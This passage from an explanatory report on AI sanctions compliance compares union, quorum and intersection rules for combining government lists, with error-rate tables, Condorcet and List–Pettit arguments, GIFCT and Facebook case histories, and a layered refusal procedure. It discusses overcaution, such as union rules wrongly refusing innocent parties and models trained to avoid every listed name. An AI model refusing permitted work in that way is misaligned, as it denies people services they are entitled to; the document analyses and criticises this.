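where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j lists from n. For true targets p is 0.7, and for innocent parties it is 0.02.

| Lists required, out of five | True targets caught | Innocent parties wrongly named |
|---|---|---|
| One (union) | 99.8% | 9.6% |
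| Two | 96.9% | 0.38% |
| Three | 83.7% | 0.008% |
| Four | 52.8% | Under 0.0001% |
| Five (intersection) | 16.8% | Under 0.0001% |

A policy of refusing any party named on at least one of the five lists (the union) would wrongly refuse 9.6 per cent of innocent parties, since an innocent party is on none of them with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent. A policy of refusing only parties named on all five would catch 0.7⁵, or 16.8 per cent, of true targets.

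Of the 1,000 trading companies in the previous section, 200 finance a militia. Refusing companies that appear on any list would stop nearly all 200 but also about 77 innocent companies. Refusing only those that appear on every list would harm almost no innocent companies but let 166 of the guilty ones through. Refusing those that appear on at least three lists would stop 167 guilty companies and probably no innocent ones.

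The provider may not need a majority. In the earlier example, helping a guilty company with a large payment was nine times as bad as refusing an innocent one. With a quorum of two, the AI helps about six guilty companies and refuses about three innocent ones, for a total harm of roughly 58 units. With a quorum of three, it helps 33 guilty companies, and the harm rises to about 294 units. Even for ordinary accounts, where refusing an innocent company was three times as bad as helping a guilty one, a quorum of two does less harm, at about 15 units against 33.

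The argument that several fallible people judge better together than one alone goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. It assumes that there is a fact to get right, such as whether a company finances a militia. By contrast, counting the lists that name judges of the International Criminal Court only measures how many governments object to their rulings. A quorum still protects these judges, because only one government has listed them.

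### When the lists copy one another

In practice, allies' lists are not independent. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two lists, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If every pair has the same correlation, n lists carry only as much weight as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The formula comes from averaging. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single estimate, but correlated errors do not cancel out as well, and the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n.

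At r = 0.8, six allied lists count as 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2 independent lists. Doubling the allies to twelve raises this only to 1.22, and adding more can never raise it above 1.25. Adding one rival's list to the original six raises the total from 1.2 to 2.2, if its errors are unrelated to the allies' errors and the provider weights the evidence properly.

The 0.8 is invented too. A provider could not calculate r from the share of names that two lists have in common, because two accurate lists would also share most of their names. The provider would need to know which entries on each list were wrong.

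In an extreme case, copying can make a simple quorum no more accurate than a single list. Suppose three of the five lists copy one intelligence file. If the file names a company, all three lists name it and the quorum of three is met. If the file does not, the other two lists cannot meet the quorum even if they agree. The quorum therefore catches 70 per cent of true targets and wrongly names 2 per cent of innocent parties, just as a single list does. It wrongly names innocent parties at about 260 times the rate calculated for independent lists.

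The provider can fix much of this by treating the three copies as one bloc, which leaves three independent votes, of which it can require two. That rule catches 78.4 per cent of true targets and wrongly flags 0.12 per cent of innocent parties. Accuracy is therefore the main argument for requiring agreement between blocs, and it applies even if the provider does not care about political balance.

### Combining names or combining grounds

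The provider could also count how many authorities accept each stated reason, or ground, for listing a person, rather than how many list that person. These two methods can give opposite answers, even if every authority reasons correctly.

List and Pettit (2002) illustrate this problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with a three-judge court. The court should find a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, another thinks there was a breach but no valid contract, and the third accepts both points. Two of the three judges accept each point, but two of the three also think the defendant is not liable.

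The same thing can happen with sanctions. Suppose three authorities will list a company if a merchant owns it and he finances a militia.

| | The merchant owns the company | He finances the militia | The authority lists the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority A | Yes | No | No |
| Authority B | No | Yes | No |
| Authority C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A provider that counts how many authorities have listed the company would serve it, since only one has. A provider that counts how many authorities accept each ground for listing would refuse it, since both grounds have majority support. Christian List and Philip Pettit call this conflict between the two methods the discursive dilemma.

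Authorities can also agree on whom to list but disagree on why. Three authorities might all list a shipping company, one for carrying weapons, one for smuggling oil and one for bribing a minister, while each rejects what the other two allege. Each ground would then have the support of only one authority. A provider could correctly tell the company that three governments had listed it, but could not say what the company had done.

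List and Pettit prove that no procedure can treat all members of a group alike, decide every question in the same way, and still turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into complete and consistent group judgments. The provider therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements, for example by letting the votes on grounds settle the conclusion and ignoring the votes on names.

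Counting grounds has a clear advantage in dealing with political listings. A provider could announce in advance which grounds it accepts, such as supplying weapons to a militia or running ransomware, and exclude sanctions on International Criminal Court judges before counting.

However, somebody would have to translate the grounds into common terms, which is difficult because authorities use different definitions and differ in how much they disclose. Tech Against Terrorism's *Who Designates Terrorism?* (2023) compares the definitions of terrorism, review processes and routes of appeal of ten countries and two institutions.

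A proposal for online platforms, published by the academic research network GNET (2021), combines the two methods. The industry would write its own value-neutral definition of violent extremism, and an independent committee would apply it to the organisations on existing lists. An AI provider could do something similar with less work by counting only listings whose published grounds it has agreed to accept. This would not resolve the dilemma over the shipping company, but the provider could send such cases to a person.

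### How two platforms relied on lists

Social media companies faced the same choice years before AI developers. In 2016 several of them set up a shared database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let one company recognise an image or video that another has removed. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry-founded body, took over the database in 2017.

The companies had no common definition of terrorism, so they at first admitted only material from organisations on the UN's sanctions list. A review of the database found that nearly all the hashes concerned Al-Qaida, Islamic State, the Taliban and other groups the UN had listed (GIFCT, 2021). The manifesto of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 did not qualify, though a later attacker in Texas cited it as an inspiration. In that review, the academics Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole argued that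 the UN's list and national lists reflect political priorities and are heavily skewed towards Islamist groups.

The list had another gap that more names would not have filled, because many violent movements no longer have a formal organisation for a government to list. In an earlier article, GNET (2021) also pointed out that the UN's criteria leave out groups that promote violence but have not yet committed a crime.

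In interviews in 2021, GIFCT's members were wary of simply adding national lists because they worried about Western bias and about undemocratic governments that put journalists and opposition parties on terrorist lists. Judging content by behaviour was also difficult, since instructions for making explosives appear in fireworks forums too.

GIFCT kept the UN list and added other criteria. Its *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) admits material if it comes from a UN-listed group, comes from the perpetrator of certain attacks, or meets standards based on behaviour. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), about 92 per cent of the hashes in its database carry a label for the type of behaviour, most often the glorification of terrorist acts. The labels can overlap, so some of this material may also be linked to UN-listed groups.

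When an item matches the database, each company treats the match as evidence and reviews the item under its own rules, so nothing is removed automatically. This safeguard depends on people checking the items, and by the end of 2025 members had given feedback on only about 2 per cent of the hashes. Anthropic joined the forum that year, but the report does not name it among the companies that use the database.

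Facebook relied on American lists instead. The Intercept's *Revealed* published a leaked copy of Facebook's list of dangerous individuals and organisations in 2021. The list contained more than 4,000 names, almost 1,000 of them sourced to the US Treasury's terrorism designations. Some entries repeated the passport and telephone numbers on the American list. Facebook put the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company in its strictest tier, along with the Somali armed group al-Shabaab. Users could not praise anyone in that tier, even for peaceful activities.

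Experts who reviewed Facebook's list for The Intercept said that it embodied American foreign policy and affected Muslim communities most. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the list stopped people from discussing organisations that may play a major part in their own government. Just Security argued that Facebook should admit that it chose whom to list itself. According to The Intercept (2023), an audit that Meta commissioned found in 2022 that the company's rules had violated Palestinians' human rights by stifling political speech. Meta later narrowed its ban on "praise" to a ban on "glorification".

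Facebook replied that it had also banned more than 250 white supremacist groups, while the UN, the EU and five national governments had together listed only thirteen. This shows how much a platform would miss if it relied on governments alone. But Facebook's harshest restrictions were on speech *about* listed parties, which asset freezes do not prohibit. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it trained its model to avoid every listed name.

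### A layered procedure

A provider can use more than one combination rule. The procedure below is an illustration that no government or standards body has adopted, and it applies different rules in turn. A request that is only *about* a listed party goes straight to the last step.

1. **Binding law.** The provider establishes which of its companies supplies the service and which sanctions bind that company. If they require a refusal, it refuses unless an exemption applies.
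2. **Blocking laws.** It checks whether a law that binds the same company forbids it to refuse on that ground. If one law requires the refusal and another forbids it, the case goes to a lawyer.
3. **UN minimum.** It refuses parties on the UN's list even if local law has not caught up. It marks the disputed Iranian entries as disputed.
4. **Cross-bloc quorum.** It refuses anyone else only if at least two blocs have listed the party on grounds that the provider has published. A listing by one bloc on such a ground leads to further questions or a hold on a payment.
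5. **Exemptions.** It drops the refusal if a licence or humanitarian exemption covers the dealing. The exemption must come from the authority whose rule caused the refusal, because a UN exemption does not lift an American ban.
6. **Conduct.** It judges the request itself by the same standard for everyone.

The logic fits in one line. Let L mean that binding law requires a refusal, B that a blocking law forbids it, U that the party is on the UN's list, Q that the quorum is met, E that an exemption applies, and D that the request is dangerous in itself. Leaving aside cases where L and B are both true and no exemption applies, the provider refuses if

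D or [not E and (L or (not B and (U or Q)))].

The term D stands outside the brackets because no listing or exemption affects it. For example, even a charity with a humanitarian exemption can't get a recipe for a bomb. The provider's software and staff carry out steps 1 to 5, and the model carries out only step 6, so the model never needs to memorise a list.

GIFCT already gives companies some similar advice. It tells them to prefer lists with clear criteria and procedures, and to compare national lists with those of multinational bodies. It does not suggest how many lists should agree.

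### Three requests

In a hypothetical case, a developer in São Paulo runs its own model and has no business outside Brazil. Brazilian law in this case enforces the UN's asset freezes, includes the UN's humanitarian exemption and doesn't forbid compliance with any of the foreign sanctions involved.

| Step | A charity's agent pays a clinic that buys power from a UN-listed militia | A judge of the International Criminal Court wants an account | A customer's agent is about to pay Zservers for rented servers |
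|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Requires refusal, as the money may benefit the militia | No duty to refuse | No duty to refuse |
| Blocking laws | None applies | None applies | None applies |
| UN minimum | Refuse | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Cross-bloc quorum | Not needed | One bloc, on a ground the provider does not accept | One bloc, on a ground it accepts, so the payment is held |
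| Exemptions | Cover the charity, which takes part in a UN aid plan | Not needed | None |
| Conduct | Ordinary payment | Ordinary account | A person reviews the published evidence |
| Result | Pay | Serve | Probably refuse |

The charity's payment goes through only because the provider looked for exemptions. Software that stopped at the first match would have blocked it. The judge gets her account in São Paulo, but an American provider would have to refuse her at the first step. American law creates that difference, so the procedure can't remove it.

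Zservers is the most uncomfortable of the three cases because the three governments that listed it are close allies and form one bloc. A strict cross-bloc quorum would therefore let the payment through, and the model's input would contain only an invoice for servers. The hold in step 4 prevents this, but it requires a person with time to read what the three governments published. A provider that handles millions of small payments might be tempted to replace that person with an automatic decision. Refusing every such payment would turn step 4 into a union rule for every ground the provider accepts, and approving them all would ignore the governments' warning.

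### Keeping the decision up to date

Governments often add and remove names, so a decision that was right can become wrong within months. The rule for combining lists affects how long a mistake lasts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all five lists wrongly name a company, and that each independently takes a year on average to remove it, with the same chance of removal every week.

Under an intersection rule, the provider can serve the company as soon as any list drops it, which takes a fifth of a year on average, or about 2.4 months. Under a quorum of three, it must wait for three removals, which take an average of 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 of a year, or about 9.4 months. Under a union rule, it must wait for the last removal, which takes about 27 months on average. A union therefore keeps innocent parties out longer, in addition to naming more of them.

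A union covers a new threat from its first listing, while a cross-bloc quorum doesn't cover it until a second bloc lists it, which may never happen. This delay is another reason to hold a large payment when only one bloc has listed the payee.

A model's training data is an unreliable source for a sanctions list, because the list can change while the model is in use. Training data that ended in October 2025 would show that the United States had sanctioned the Brazilian judge Alexandre de Moraes, but not that it lifted the sanctions in December. The data would also omit anyone listed after October.

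A well-designed live lookup avoids both errors. The software should check the official lists at the time of each decision and record the date and version of each list. When a list changes, the software should reapply the combination rule to everyone affected, including customers it has already refused. If the lookup conflicts with the model's memory, the model should follow the lookup. The provider can test this by asking for help on behalf of someone recently removed from a list.

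The lookup must also cover licences, such as the one that allowed dealings with Syria's President while he was still on the SDN List. If an official website is down, the provider can hold payments until the site is back, but it has no reason to stop the model from translating a letter.

Meta's experience in Syria shows how far a refusal policy can lag behind events. In late 2024, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an armed group on both the UN and US lists, was about to overthrow the Assad government. Facebook removed two posts that relayed speeches by HTS leaders, including one post by a self-described journalist. HTS took Damascus the day after the second post. The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) reports that Meta relaxed its rules for statements by the new President in February 2025 but kept the change confidential, so Syrians could not know what they were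 allowed to share.

A majority of the Oversight Board wanted both posts restored because people in a fast-moving war needed the information. A minority objected that both posts passed on orders to kill and told civilians little about how to stay safe. The United States revoked one of its terrorist designations of HTS in July 2025. When the Board published its decision that October, the UN still listed the group and Meta was still considering whether to remove it from its own list. When lists disagree in this way, a union rule (restrict a group on any list) keeps the restriction, while an intersection rule (restrict only groups on every list) lifts it. If a provider hasn't published which rule it follows, users can't tell whether the restriction applies. In another case, the Board asked Meta at least to link to the American lists from its public rules.

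### Where the procedure breaks down

The procedure cannot resolve a true conflict of laws. If CEDINIQ, the Cuban research centre, asks an American developer's Frankfurt subsidiary to draft a contract, American and EU law conflict, so L and B are both true. Counting more lists would not help, because neither duty depends on how many other governments agree with it. The procedure can only detect the conflict before the model answers, so that a lawyer can apply for a licence.

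The discretionary steps can also create a legal problem. Suppose two blocs have listed a Chinese electronics company. If the provider's subsidiary in Shanghai refuses the company because of those listings, it may be breaching Chinese law by carrying out foreign sanctions, even though it consulted several lists. Step 2 should catch this, but only if the provider understands every blocking law that applies to it.

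A state could also list parties to sway the quorum. Under a simple quorum, it could persuade a few allies to copy its entries. Counting by bloc defeats this tactic because more allies in the same bloc add no votes. It also stops a bloc from gaining votes by splitting one list into several. But two rival governments could still agree to list each other's enemies, and both entries would then reach the quorum without either government believing the other's evidence. A government could also rewrite its grounds for a listing to match those the provider has published, for example by describing political support for a group as help with its weapons.

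A fixed quorum resists manipulation in one sense. With only two outcomes, refuse or serve, a government that wants a party refused can do no better than list it, and one that wants the party served can do no better than leave it off. Subtler strategies help only if governments trade votes across several names. But this gives governments an incentive only to reveal what they want, whatever the evidence. And the more AI services adopt the same quorum, the more effect a listing has, and the harder governments will try to obtain one.

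Finally, the provider has to choose the blocs. Turkey belongs to NATO but has often disagreed with the United States over sanctions on Russia, and India buys arms from both Russia and the United States. Giving either country its own bloc makes a quorum easier to reach, while placing it in a larger bloc takes away its separate vote. The provider could base the decision on how often the country copies others' listings, and publish its reasons. It would still be deciding which governments count as independent, and some of them would object.
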